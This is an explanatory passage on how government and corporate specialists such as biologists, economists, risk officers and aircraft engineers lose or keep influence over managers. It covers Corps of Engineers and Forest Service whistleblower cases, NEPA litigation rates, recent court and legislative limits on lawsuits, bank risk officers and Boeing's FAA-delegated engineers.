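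The pressure had grown as construction funding fell. Carter (2001), in *Army Corps of Engineers*, reports that this funding dropped from an average of $4 billion a year in the 1960s and 1970s to $1.4 billion in the 1990s, in 1999 dollars. The Corps's leaders wanted to increase the civil works budget by 20 per cent by 2005. The chief of engineers, Joe Ballard, defended this as an effort to identify the country's unmet needs from published information. Some employees told the investigators that they had no confidence in the integrity of the Corps's studies, but had presumably kept working on them.

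### A regional forester and a timber planner

John Mumma ran the Forest Service's Northern Region, which included Montana's national forests. He was a line officer, so his case concerns pressure on a manager rather than a specialist. The region was supposed to sell 1.1 billion board feet of timber in 1990 and fell nearly 30 per cent short. At the end of August 1991, Mumma announced that he would retire rather than accept a transfer to Washington. He had worked for the Service for 28 years, according to High Country News.

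The people Dennison (1991) interviewed that week disagreed about the cause. Jeff DeBonis, who led a group of dissident Forest Service employees, called it a "coup by anti-environmental hard-liners". One of Mumma's forest supervisors blamed the timber shortfall. Max Peterson, a former chief, blamed Congress for failing to settle which roadless land in Montana and Idaho should become wilderness. He thought this left the region with too little available land to meet its targets.

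Dale Robertson, the chief who ordered the transfer, said in the interview published by the Forest History Society that he had received complaints about Mumma from many sources, including whistleblowers and Mumma's own forest supervisors. He had given Mumma poor performance ratings for two years. Robertson admitted that members of Congress from Idaho and Montana were "on my back all the time" about the region, but said they never asked him to remove Mumma. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, since a region that misses its timber targets will probably also get poor ratings from a chief under pressure to meet them. A House subcommittee had examined the Service's personnel practices in October 1990, but that was the year before Mumma left.

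DeBonis's own case involved more pressure than punishment. In the late 1980s he planned timber sales on Oregon's Willamette National Forest. According to PEER's *Jeff DeBonis*, his district ranger ordered him to change his comments on a sale because they sounded like an environmental group's. DeBonis rewrote them, then took the originals to a local conservation group and urged it to use them. Taylor had described this kind of alliance between insiders and outsiders, except that here the insider had to work in secret.

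In 1989 DeBonis sent Robertson an open letter urging the Service to "quit meeting the cut and start meeting the laws", as quoted in National Forest Advocates' *National Whistleblower Day*. He also founded the Association of Forest Service Employees for Environmental Ethics. The timber industry wanted the Service to fire him, and he expected it to, but it did not. He ran the association alongside his job, then left to run it full time, as BuildingGreen's *Resisting the Forest Service* recounts. He later founded PEER.

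Robertson thought such dissent was inevitable once the Service had recruited so many environmentalists. He seems to have minded the publicity more than the criticism. When the Northern Region's forest supervisors wrote him that the agency was "out of control", he planned to visit them and talk it over. But somebody leaked the letter, and he told them it had badly damaged the Service's reputation in Washington.

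### The economist and the N value

Donald Sweeney ran the economic part of the Upper Mississippi locks study from 1993 until the Corps removed him in 1998. His group had found that large-scale construction would cost far more than it was worth. McLeod, editor of the magazine *Big River*, reports Sweeney's claim that the Corps removed him because he refused to change the data.

The dispute later centred on N, a number in the group's model that described how readily grain shippers would abandon barges as river transport became more expensive. With a higher N, more shippers would find another way to sell their grain, so longer locks would bring smaller benefits. An expert panel put N between 1 and 2, and the Corps's economists used 1.5. In June 1999 Colonel James Mudd, who commanded the Corps's Rock Island District, told the economists to use 1.2.

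Mudd's figure came from a survey of grain in Iowa. His staff gave N a value of 1 in the east of the state, nearest the river, 1.5 in the centre and 2 in the west. They weighted the average of these values by how much of each area's corn went to the river, and applied the result to all grain in the study. Sweeney objected that this ignored how much buyers were willing to pay, and that each route should have its own N. He added that putting an average N into a nonlinear formula does not give the average demand, just as the square of an average is not the average of the squares.

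In February 2000 Sweeney took his evidence to the Office of Special Counsel, the independent federal agency that handles whistleblowers' complaints. The Army inspector general issued a report in November. According to McLeod, it found that Mudd had ordered a value he knew was mathematically flawed, against his economists' advice, and that two generals had created the climate that led to this. Government Executive's *Army IG says Corps of Engineers rigged data on huge project* (2000) reports that the investigators also saw "strong indications" of similar bias elsewhere in the Corps. Carter notes that they found no evidence of blatant fraud.

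The three officers received letters of admonishment. According to Mudd's letter, the Army had not formally reprimanded him because he had believed his own method was more reasonable. In a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Army Corps of Engineers* (2002), Mudd insisted that the figure of 1.2 came from the only data available and accused Sweeney of wasting millions of dollars on a useless model.

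Mudd's criticism of the model had merit. A National Academy of Sciences panel praised the theory behind it but found that the model applied that theory inadequately and that the estimates of how much grain would go by barge had little empirical basis. Sweeney agreed that the model had not been ready to calculate benefits when he lost the post. But these faults did not justify a commander's decision to overrule the economists in favour of a number that made construction look better, because an unreliable model could not support building the locks either.

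The Army secretary told the Corps to restore any rights or benefits Sweeney had lost, and the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2001) gave him its first award for public servants. In November 2002, when he was due to receive another award, a Corps lawyer warned him not to discuss Corps projects. The Corps's chief counsel said this was no gag order, only a reminder of terms Sweeney had accepted when he went on loan to a university (Quaid, 2002, *Corps clamps down on whistle blower*). The study was still under way, and Sweeney complained that the Corps had returned to an older model that would overstate the benefits.

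### Protection for the job but not the post

Federal employees have unusually strong job protection. Agencies generally need a reason to dismiss them, and Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (1998) traces the first statutory protection against reprisals for whistleblowing to a 1978 law. An employee can ask the Special Counsel to investigate a reprisal, or disclose wrongdoing through it, as Sweeney did. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2000) describes the second procedure:

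1. The employee discloses a violation of law, gross mismanagement or waste, an abuse of authority, or a substantial danger to public health or safety.
2. If the Special Counsel finds a substantial likelihood that the disclosure is right, it requires the agency to investigate and report within 60 days.
3. The Special Counsel checks the agency's report, then sends it to the President and Congress and makes it public.

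The accused organisation therefore investigates itself, though outsiders can read the result. In Sweeney's case, the Defense Department asked for four extensions and took more than nine months. The procedure can expose wrongdoing, but the Special Counsel has no power to change the project.

A more basic limit on whistleblower protection is that, under NEPA, a manager who reads a biologist's warning and approves the project anyway has usually broken no law, so the biologist has no wrongdoing to report. The protection is much more useful to a specialist whose manager falsifies the analysis.

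Specialists can also lose influence while keeping their jobs. Robertson explained that he could not simply fire a senior executive like Mumma but could transfer him, because senior executives accept the possibility of transfer when they take the job. Sweeney stayed on the payroll after he lost control of the study. To show that a transfer was a reprisal, an employee has to address any other reason the agency gives for it. Fong's *Whistleblower Protection and the Office of Special Counsel* covers the test that the board hearing these cases adopted in the 1980s, which let an agency win by showing that it would have taken the same action anyway. Congress made this harder to prove in 1989.

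Speaking publicly is riskier than using the official procedure. In the summer of 2025, EPA employees signed an open letter of dissent. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that the agency put nearly 150 employees on leave, suspended many of them without pay for two weeks and fired at least 16. The Democrats are political opponents of the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, but they cite EPA's own ethics office, which had concluded that the signers were exercising their right to free speech. Bogardus (2026) reports that Zeldin defended the punishments to Congress in April 2026.

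### How typical these cases are

PEER helped publicise much of this evidence, publishing the Alaska office's internal emails and filing Sweeney's disclosure. Because PEER exists to help employees in trouble, it tends to find the worst cases, and reporters tend to prefer those with incriminating notes.

Surveys can reach people who never contact such a group, but they have a similar problem if mainly aggrieved people reply. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, surveyed more than 1,500 EPA scientists. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *House panel probes political censorship science EPA* reports that the group's representative told Congress the results showed political appointees meddling in research, including by "falsifying data and fabricating results". So many replies are hard to dismiss as the complaints of a few disgruntled people, but they can't show how common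 interference was unless we know how many scientists received the questionnaire and didn't respond. The 2008 Forest Service survey is a better guide to ordinary experience because it had a 53 per cent response rate and asked about NEPA work in general. Its respondents described deadlines, targets and fear of lawsuits more than persecution.

GAO avoided the problem in Alaska by interviewing everyone in the two sections. The complaints it counted were fairly mundane, even though the office had a bad reputation. Nearly half of the eleven assessment analysts said the process for writing assessments was unclear, and five said they or other experts had trouble getting clear information about what companies would build.

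Punishment may therefore be rare while absorption is common, since managers have no reason to punish a specialist who has stopped objecting, and reporters have nothing to write about. A single transfer can also affect people who were never at risk of being transferred. DeBonis spoke of "an extremely high feeling of paranoia" in the Northern Region after Mumma left, although one of Mumma's forest supervisors criticised the decision in a newspaper under his own name. The scientists who talked to Yardley about the Alaska office would not give their names, even those who had already found other government jobs.

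## What happens to specialists when lawsuits become a weaker threat

Specialists whose managers ignore them can still hope that someone outside the agency will sue. Since 2023, Congress, the courts and the White House have all weakened the threat of a lawsuit. If Taylor was right that managers listen to biologists partly because they fear lawsuits, managers should now listen less. How much less depends on how large the threat was before.

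### How often opponents sue

The Forest Service carries out more NEPA reviews than any other agency. Fleischman, Struthers and colleagues (2020), in *US Forest Service Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, analysed the agency's records of 33,976 decisions from 2005 to 2018. Opponents had taken 292 of those decisions to court.

| Level of review | Decisions | Share that led to a lawsuit |
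|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | 27,961 | Under 1% |
| Environmental assessment | 5,377 | 2% |
| Environmental impact statement | 638 | 12% |

Of the 241 cases that had ended, the Service won 67 per cent, settled 12 per cent and lost 21 per cent, or about 50 cases in fourteen years. An earlier study, covering 1989 to 2008, found that it won 54 per cent.

In *Response to the journal of forestry article*, Morgan, Niccolucci and Berg (2021) objected that the data did not support several of the paper's conclusions, and stressed that litigation rates varied substantially by type of review, purpose and region. Fleischman replied that he could not tell what they disagreed about, since the original paper had also described variation by type of review and region. He did find it interesting that lawsuits were more common in the Northern Region, which John Mumma once ran.

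The critics' point matters more here than the reply suggests. Special-use permits, for things like private cabins, outfitters and communication towers, were the most common purpose of the decisions, at 38 per cent, and few people sue over a cabin. A ranger planning a timber sale in Montana faces the local risk of a lawsuit over timber sales, which the national average does not show.

The number of lawsuits across the whole government has been fairly steady. *Judging NEPA* (Austin, Carter and colleagues) reports an average of 108 new cases a year from 1974 to 1997, rising to 150 in 2002. For the George W. Bush and Obama years, *Presidential Politics and Judicial Review* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2017) reports fewer than 15 cases a year involving categorical exclusions, fewer than 60 involving environmental assessments, and about as many involving impact statements. Agencies were completing hundreds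 of impact statements and tens of thousands of assessments a year.

The chance of winning has varied much more. Under Bush, plaintiffs won 48 per cent of district court cases before judges appointed by Democratic presidents and 31 per cent before those appointed by Republicans. Under Obama, the figures fell to 24 and 14 per cent. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover*, which covers more than 1,400 cases, found that 26 per cent of rulings identified a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it. A biologist's written objection has therefore been more useful to plaintiffs under some presidents, and before some judges, than others.

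### Why a rare lawsuit can still influence managers

In the earlier example, a manager would pay for a change if it cost less than p × Δq × D, where p is the chance of a suit, Δq is the added risk of losing it if a specialist's objection went unanswered, and D is the cost of the delay. Moving the road away from the spawning stream cost $900,000. With Δq at 0.4 and D at $10 million, the average litigation rate for an environmental assessment would justify spending only $80,000, and the rate for an impact statement $480,000. A manager who relied on either average would not move the road.

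Mortimer, Stern and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental and social risks*, surveyed Forest Service project leaders online about how they chose between an assessment and a full impact statement. Under official guidance, the choice should depend on how likely the project is to have significant environmental effects. The leaders' answers suggested that it more often depended on the threat of litigation, how well they thought the document would stand up in court, and how much public and political interest there was.

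Opponents sue over 12 per cent of impact statements, partly because project leaders choose the full statement when they already expect trouble. The rate therefore doesn't show that long documents provoke lawsuits. The low overall rate is also hard to interpret. Opponents may rarely sue because they rarely object, or because the Service changes the projects they would have objected to. Fleischman and colleagues cite later research in which planners said they had made projects less ambitious to prevent lawsuits. If that is common, the number of lawsuits understates how much the threat of them affects projects.

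Mortimer and colleagues also examined court decisions and found that impact statements did not appear to be more defensible than assessments. They concluded that the Service might be spending money and time on full statements unnecessarily. Managers use statements for the most contested projects, though, so an equal record on these harder cases could still mean that statements help. If the finding is right, however, managers responded strongly to the threat of litigation without learning from it what judges wanted.

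The survey only partly supports Taylor's argument. It shows that expected lawsuits affect decisions inside the agency, but the decision it covered was which document to write, and a manager can write a longer document without changing where any road is built.

### New limits on NEPA lawsuits since 2023

Congress amended NEPA in June 2023. The amendments normally limit an impact statement to two years and 150 pages (300 for an extraordinarily complex project) and an assessment to one year and 75 pages. They also let a project's sponsor draft either document under the agency's supervision, which the New York appeals court had refused to allow in 1972. An agency that only supervises can manage with fewer specialists, so this change weakens the first link in Taylor's chain.

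The next change came from a case about sightseeing flights over national parks near San Francisco. In *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration*, in November 2024, two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel said that the Council on Environmental Quality had never had the authority to issue binding rules. Neither side had raised that question. In January 2025 a majority of the full court's judges said the panel had not needed to decide that question, but President Trump had already ordered the Council to propose withdrawing its rules. The withdrawal took effect in April 2025.

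The law firm Carlton Fields' *NEPA* explains why replacing the rules with guidance hurts plaintiffs. They usually relied on the rules' detailed minimum requirements to show that an agency had left out a step. Guidance does not bind an agency, so a plaintiff gains little by showing that staff ignored it.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* on 29 May 2025. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had approved an 88-mile line to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court threw out the approval, partly because the board had not properly analysed the extra drilling and refining the line would lead to. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, although three of the eight justices who took part gave narrower reasons. Troutman Pepper Locke's *One-Track Mind* (2025) identifies two holdings: courts must defer substantially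 to agencies about the scope and contents of a review, and an agency need not consider the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. The Court added that a flaw in an impact statement does not necessarily cancel the approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have rejected the project after a better analysis.

In the summer of 2025 the main permitting departments replaced their NEPA procedures. The Agriculture Department, which includes the Forest Service, finalized its new rules on 2 April 2026. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Shuts Public Out of National Forest Projects, Wildlife Killings* (2026) says that the Forest Service will no longer announce most projects to the public before approving them, and may never disclose some logging of more than 2,000 acres. The Center is suing over the rules, so it has reason to emphasize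 their worst effects. If this description is accurate, many potential litigants will not hear of a project while a biologist is still arguing about it.

The latest change is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The House approved the Senate's version by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026), and Trump signed it two days later. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that opponents of energy projects now have 150 days to sue. The general limit for such cases is six years. The new deadline may matter less than that difference suggests, since the Breakthrough Institute found that projects typically faced their first challenge within six months of approval. Many groups will have to file somewhat sooner, and small ones without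 lawyers on hand may miss the deadline.

### How the lower courts have responded

Judges have taken *Seven County* seriously. The D.C. Circuit, which had started the era of strict enforcement with *Calvert Cliffs'*, wrote in a pipeline case that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or at least should be (reported by ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers). *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found courts applying the decision to full statements and also to environmental assessments, which agencies write far more often.

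By 6 August 2025, lower courts had ruled on the merits of 17 NEPA cases, and plaintiffs had won three. NAEP, a professional association for people who prepare environmental reviews, counted 13 appeals court decisions published in 2025 after *Seven County* and found that agencies won 12. Agencies won 72 per cent of appeals over the whole of 2025, including the months before the ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026) reported in March that only three courts had cancelled an agency action since the ruling. IAIA's *Recent U.S. Case Law* (2026), a presentation to an association of impact assessors, noted that agencies had won every appeal decided so far that year and that few people were appealing.

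These numbers are small, and agencies already won most cases before 2025, but the political pattern makes the change look more important. Plaintiffs did far better under Bush than under Obama, so they might have expected to do well under Trump, but they have done badly. Many of the reviews in these cases date from before Trump returned to office, however, which is a reason for caution.

*Ute Indian Tribe v. United States Department of the Interior*, a July 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, shows how hard it can be to tell what *Seven County* changed. The Bureau of Reclamation had agreed to let Utah take water from Flaming Gorge reservoir in exchange for leaving water in the Green River for endangered fish. It wrote an environmental assessment and found no significant impact. The tribe argued that the Bureau's water modelling had not properly allowed for a 110-year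 decline in supply or for climate change. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had made a similar comment during the review.

Judge Jill Parrish quoted *Seven County* on deference and ruled for the Bureau, but relied mainly on a 2023 appeals court decision that had rejected almost the same argument two years before *Seven County*. Parrish found it sufficient that the Bureau had acknowledged the concern and said it had included it in the final modelling. A government biologist's objection was in the record and an outsider sued over it, but neither the objection nor the lawsuit changed the contract. The older, stricter standard would probably have produced the same result.

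### What the theory predicts

When judges defer more to agencies, Δq falls, because they are less likely to rule against an agency for leaving an objection unanswered. In the road example, with a 0.3 chance of a suit, a drop in Δq from 0.4 to just below 0.3 is enough for the manager to keep the original route. If judges let projects continue while the agency repairs its study, losing a suit harms the agency less, so D falls. If outsiders don't hear about projects, p falls. The next table adds these changes one at a time, using invented numbers that halve each quantity.

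| Situation | p | Δq | D | Most the manager would spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.3 | 0.4 | $10m | $1,200,000 |
| Courts defer more | 0.3 | 0.2 | $10m | $600,000 |
| Courts also leave approvals in place | 0.3 | 0.2 | $5m | $300,000 |
| Fewer outsiders also hear of the project | 0.15 | 0.2 | $5m | $150,000 |

Because the quantities multiply, three moderate reductions together remove seven-eighths of the specialist's leverage. The biologist could still get a culvert widened for $100,000 but could no longer get the road moved. On Taylor's account, agencies should keep making cheap project changes but rarely make expensive ones.

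Some specialists should also lose more leverage than others. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *NEPA Narrowed* (2025) suggests that litigants may turn to other environmental and land-use laws. A biologist who studies a species protected by the Endangered Species Act can still point to a substantive standard, as the owl biologists did. A biologist who studies an unlisted trout, or a sociologist who studies a town, has much less law to cite. If Friesema and Culhane were right that lawsuits helped create the specialists' posts, agencies should also see less reason to replace those who leave.

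If an agency has learned, however, its managers should keep moving some roads even when the legal risk no longer justifies doing so. Because the threat of lawsuits is weaker, researchers can observe this for the first time since the early 1970s. They would need to compare similar projects from before and after May 2025, using internal drafts as well as published documents.

### The Forest Service in 2025 and 2026

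The Forest Service's reorganisation will affect many of its specialists. *Reorganization and what comes next* (Schultz, 2026) sets out the chief's case for moving resources and authority closer to the forests. State directors will take over from the regional offices. NRDC, an environmental group that opposes the plan, says in *The Hollowing of the Forest Service* that the agency intends to close about 57 of its 77 research facilities. Tom Schultz, the chief, told a House subcommittee in July that the changes would not hurt research or firefighting (Heller, 2026, *Schultz bats away criticisms on Forest Service reorg*).

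Employees have complained about the plan through whistleblower procedures. On 8 June 2026 the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, sent Congress a letter based on anonymous disclosures. According to *Forest Service employees challenge USDA on agency shakeup* (Heller, 2026), the letter said that as many as 1,900 people might have to relocate, compared with the 500 predicted by the deputy agriculture secretary, and that the plan would affect 6,500 of the agency's roughly 30,000 employees. Business operations would be the most affected office, with up to 1,590 people.

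The evidence doesn't support treating this as the result Taylor's theory predicts, in which the courts step back and the specialists lose their jobs. The letter is about relocation, not managers overruling biologists, and business operations handles the agency's administration rather than its environmental reviews. Neither the employees nor their chief attributed the plan to weaker lawsuits.

Schultz has given two other reasons, money and political direction. Schultz told Congress, "We can't hire staff and have staff in excess of the money we have", as quoted in PBS's *U.S. Forest Service cuts raise concerns on protecting public lands*. In a May letter, Schultz (2026) added that the budget could not sustain the agency's buildings, which need $3 billion in overdue maintenance. When Deseret News (2026) asked about the principles behind the reorganisation, Schultz said that it "probably starts,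 first and foremost, with the president", and that the agriculture secretary had followed up in July 2025.

Political direction explains the timing better than the court ruling does. Trump ordered changes to NEPA on the first day of his second term, four months before *Seven County*. The secretary's plan came less than two months after the decision, leaving managers very little time to notice they were losing fewer cases and conclude they needed fewer biologists.

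The specialists' work was also shrinking long before the ruling, while the courts still enforced NEPA fairly strictly. Fleischman and colleagues found that the Service started 2,716 categorical exclusions in 2005 and 1,218 in 2018. New environmental assessments fell from 614 in 2009 to 153 in 2018, and new impact statements fell from more than 60 a year to 19. No change in NEPA law explained the decline. Fleischman and colleagues suspected budgets, retirements and fire, as firefighting's share of the agency's funding had risen from 17 per cent in 1995 to 51 per cent in 2014. Morgan and colleagues disputed part of this because they found that the budgets supporting NEPA work were flat to increasing. Fleischman replied that the increase was not statistically significant and that the paper had offered the explanation only as a likely one.

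The causes may still reinforce one another. An agency that expects judges to accept less thorough analysis risks less by losing the specialists who made it thorough. Travis Annatoyn, a former Interior Department lawyer quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Travis Annatoyn Speaks with Law360 on NEPA Reviews* (2026), says agencies and developers have become more confident about defending their reviews. The reorganisation could also weaken specialists regardless of how courts rule. Regional staff reviewed local documents without working for the ranger who wanted the project. If their jobs move to the districts, they may join projects earlier, but they will depend more on that ranger.

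Nobody can yet separate these effects cleanly, because the same government changed the rules, the staff and the agency's priorities within about a year. Comparing projects would help. Budget cuts should weaken every specialist in an office, including those working on projects that nobody would have challenged. The court ruling should matter most for projects in places where opponents used to sue and for harms that no other law covers. Political direction should have the most effect on projects the administration wants, such as logging and mining, and its effects should partly reverse under a different president.

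### The case for making lawsuits harder

Not everyone who wanted these changes was hostile to environmental protection. Two of the four senators behind the December 2026 law are Democrats. One of them, Sheldon Whitehouse, wanted it to produce more renewable energy projects (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*). Some clean energy advocates also considered the reforms crucial for moving away from fossil fuels, although some environmentalists were sceptical (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026, *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles*).

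Delay is their main complaint. In the Breakthrough Institute's data, the median project that opponents challenged spent 19 months in court, and 7 per cent spent more than six years there. Energy projects waited a median of three years between final approval and the final court decision. Agencies won most of these cases, so many projects waited for a judge to confirm that the review had been lawful. The Institute favours faster permitting, and its figures describe only the projects that ended up in court. The median Forest Service review took 131 days and did not go to court. But a developer choosing where to build a transmission line can't know in advance whether the project will be challenged in court.

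The Institute's main example is the Smokey Project, which would have thinned and burned about 7,000 acres of California's Mendocino National Forest to reduce wildfire risk. A Montana group, Conservation Congress, sued in 2013 to protect the northern spotted owl. In 2017 a court found that the Forest Service had not looked hard enough at the owl's habitat or at alternatives, and stopped the work. The Service supplied more information, the court lifted its order in March 2018, and an appeals court ruled for the Service in 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the whole site.

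The Institute admits that nobody can say how much the thinning would have helped, but argues that the lawsuit probably did the owl more harm than the project could have. That is plausible, though the work was lawful again for more than two years before the fire. The Service satisfied the judge by supplying more analysis, which is more awkward for Taylor's argument. Four and a half years of litigation produced a better explanation of the project, but the owls still lost their forest.

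Defensive paperwork is the other strong complaint, and Mortimer and colleagues' survey supports it. If project leaders choose full statements out of fear, and those statements do no better in court, specialists are spending years on documents that protect neither the forest nor the agency. A weaker threat of lawsuits might free a biologist to spend that time in the field or in planning meetings. Forest Service team members cared more than line officers about avoiding lawsuits, so some may welcome the change. But the extra time will give them more influence only if the ranger still wants to hear from them.

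The reforms also differ in how much they weaken specialists. A 150-day limit shortens the time a project spends in doubt, but a judge who hears the case can still examine an unanswered objection as closely as before. Deference weakens the objection itself, and keeping projects secret until approval prevents outsiders from supporting it in time. Congress could have shortened the wait without the other two changes, and specialists would have kept most of their leverage.

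## Mandated specialists inside private companies

Specialists in private companies seldom had the leverage that specialists in government agencies lose when lawsuits become weaker. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, not companies, and a company can treat its internal assessments as trade secrets. Outsiders usually have no right to challenge those assessments in court. They can sue over an injury after it happens, and an ignored warning may help them win, but by then the company has long since overruled the specialist. The risk of such a suit also gives managers a reason to keep warnings out of writing, as managers did in the Alaska oil leasing office.

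Companies can also dismiss their specialists more easily than agencies can. Most American companies can fire an employee without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. Jeff DeBonis gave a conservation group his original comments on a timber sale and kept his job at the Forest Service. An engineer who gave an outside group a company's test report could expect to be fired and perhaps sued for breach of confidentiality.

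Agency and company managers both have targets to meet, but a district ranger who is late with a timber sale will not lose it to a rival agency. A company that delays a product may lose customers to a competitor. This pressure makes company managers impatient with objections, but it can also help a specialist. When a regulator can hold up a profitable product, delay may cost so much that even a small chance of it justifies an expensive change.

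Companies have other advantages. A chief executive can cancel or redesign a product in a day, without publishing a draft and waiting for comments, and a specialist with direct access to the chief executive has only one person to persuade. The company may also bear some of the harm itself. While the Corps loses nothing when a dam kills trout, a bank that ignores its risk managers may fail, so its owners have their own reason to want good ones.

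Lawmakers have tried to strengthen specialists inside companies by giving those in banks senior rank, giving those in aircraft factories the regulator's authority, and restricting the dismissal of data protection officers in Europe.

### Chief risk officers in banks

A chief risk officer oversees a bank's exposure to losses across all its businesses. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010 to see whether having one made a bank more careful, and found that it seemed to make banks less careful. According to the University of Toronto, where Kim Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives, which were swaps, credit derivatives and privately traded options. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's ability to repay.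 The same banks made no greater use of futures and forwards, which are older and safer derivatives.

JP Morgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and by 2008 its credit derivatives had grown more than twentyfold. The whole market boomed in those years, so the comparison across banks is better evidence than this example.

Pernell and colleagues trace many of the appointments to laws and regulations that followed the financial scandals of the early 2000s. Chief executives promoted their risk experts to show compliance. But by then the experts had stopped promising to minimise risk and were offering to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", the profit a bank earns for the risk it takes. They had gained influence in the crises of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, and they changed their aims to prove their worth. Other managers may also have become less careful once somebody senior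 was responsible for risk.

This casts some doubt on the second link in Taylor's chain, that recruits bring the neglected value with them, because a risk manager hired in 2002 may have cared mostly about returns. But Pernell points out that many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers and had much less trouble with derivatives, so the post alone can't explain what happened.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reached a more favourable conclusion about much the same period. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of American banking assets in 2007, and scored the strength of each one's risk management every year. The score combined six facts:

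- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether the committee met more often than the average one.

The main measure of risk was the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, which was 4.7 per cent for the average bank. A rise of one standard deviation in the score, roughly a typical difference between banks, went with losses 5.4 per cent smaller the following year, or 13.2 per cent smaller in comparisons of each bank with itself over time. The average bank's loss on those days would therefore fall from 4.7 per cent to about 4.4 or 4.1 per cent, a modest but useful improvement.

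Cautious banks may choose both lower risks and stronger risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this, since the banks that did worst in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards, which suggests that banks have settled habits. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of such habits, but a bank that turns cautious after a bad year might still both cut its risks and promote its risk officer. Further statistical tests suggested that such shifts could not explain the whole result.

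The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Pernell and colleagues looked at what banks held, while Ellul and Yerramilli looked mainly at how far banks' shares fell on bad days. A risk officer might encourage derivatives trading and still make the bank more careful about its loans. The crisis years fit this reading fairly well. Banks that had scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and smaller share losses on bad days in 2007 and 2008, but Ellul and Yerramilli found no significant difference in these banks' holdings of derivatives for trading.

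Cause and effect may also run the other way. In the same data, banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk management the next year. A bank that plans to trade more swaps has reason to hire someone who understands them, which would produce a correlation between risk officers and derivatives even if the officers never encouraged trading.

Neither study isolates what happens when a law forces a bank to create the post. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of board members, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen summarise their study of the effects in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023). They compared banks that had to make changes with banks that already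 complied. Both groups faced the act's other rules, so those rules should not explain a difference between them. A second comparison used banks just below the $10 billion threshold.

The mandate had no clear effect on risk. The researchers ran 120 versions of the analysis, using several measures of risk. Risk fell significantly in 3 per cent of them, rose significantly in 14 per cent and showed no significant change in the other 83 per cent. The evidence is thinner for chief risk officers than for committees, because too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold for the second comparison.

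This study is the most relevant of the three to Taylor's argument, because an assessment duty also creates posts that managers did not ask for. Ellul and Yerramilli's score was high where a bank paid its risk officer well and put experienced people on the committee. A law can require a bank to have both, but a bank that sees them as a nuisance can comply without listening to either.

### Engineers who approve aircraft for the regulator

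The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to review every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the work. At Boeing, about 1,400 people on the company's payroll belonged to a unit that approved items on the FAA's behalf. Because Boeing needed their approval, an engineer who withheld it could delay the work, a power that no biologist has under NEPA.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A poorly designed flight-control system contributed to both accidents, and the model was grounded for 20 months. According to Fortune (2024), critics in Congress said managers had put undue pressure on the employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf.

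The FAA made similar accusations about the South Carolina factory that builds the 787. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the agency alleged that between November 2017 and July 2019 employees in two of these units reported to managers who did not hold approved positions. It also accused Boeing of unduly pressuring or interfering with unit members. The FAA proposed a $1.07 million fine for the improper reporting structure, a trivial sum for Boeing. Grounding an aircraft is a far more serious threat, but the FAA cannot realistically do that every time a manager pressures an engineer.

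In a 2021 FAA survey of members of the Boeing unit, 35 per cent raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, according to Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that the FAA interviewed only 32 people, so the percentage is imprecise and represents about eleven of them. The agency treated the result as preliminary and planned an anonymous survey of the entire unit. Boeing said it had told managers to respect the unit's independence. In Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*, the company said it had ordered staff to show these engineers the same deference as they would the regulator.

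The Senate Commerce Committee collected whistleblowers' accounts of pressure on engineers at manufacturers besides Boeing. The whistleblowers also said the FAA offices overseeing manufacturers were understaffed, which weakened the outside support an engineer could expect. Because the committee sought out people with complaints, its report can't show how common the pressure was.

Congress had changed the certification law in 2020. According to the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell (2024), who chaired the committee, the law strengthened the FAA's oversight and put the agency in charge of these employees. Boeing also reorganised the unit's management. The law required a study by outside experts, who reported in February 2024. They credited Boeing with reducing the opportunities for interference and retaliation but warned that some remained, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking"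 (quoted in The Air Current). A furlough ranking helps decide whom the company sends home without pay when work is short.
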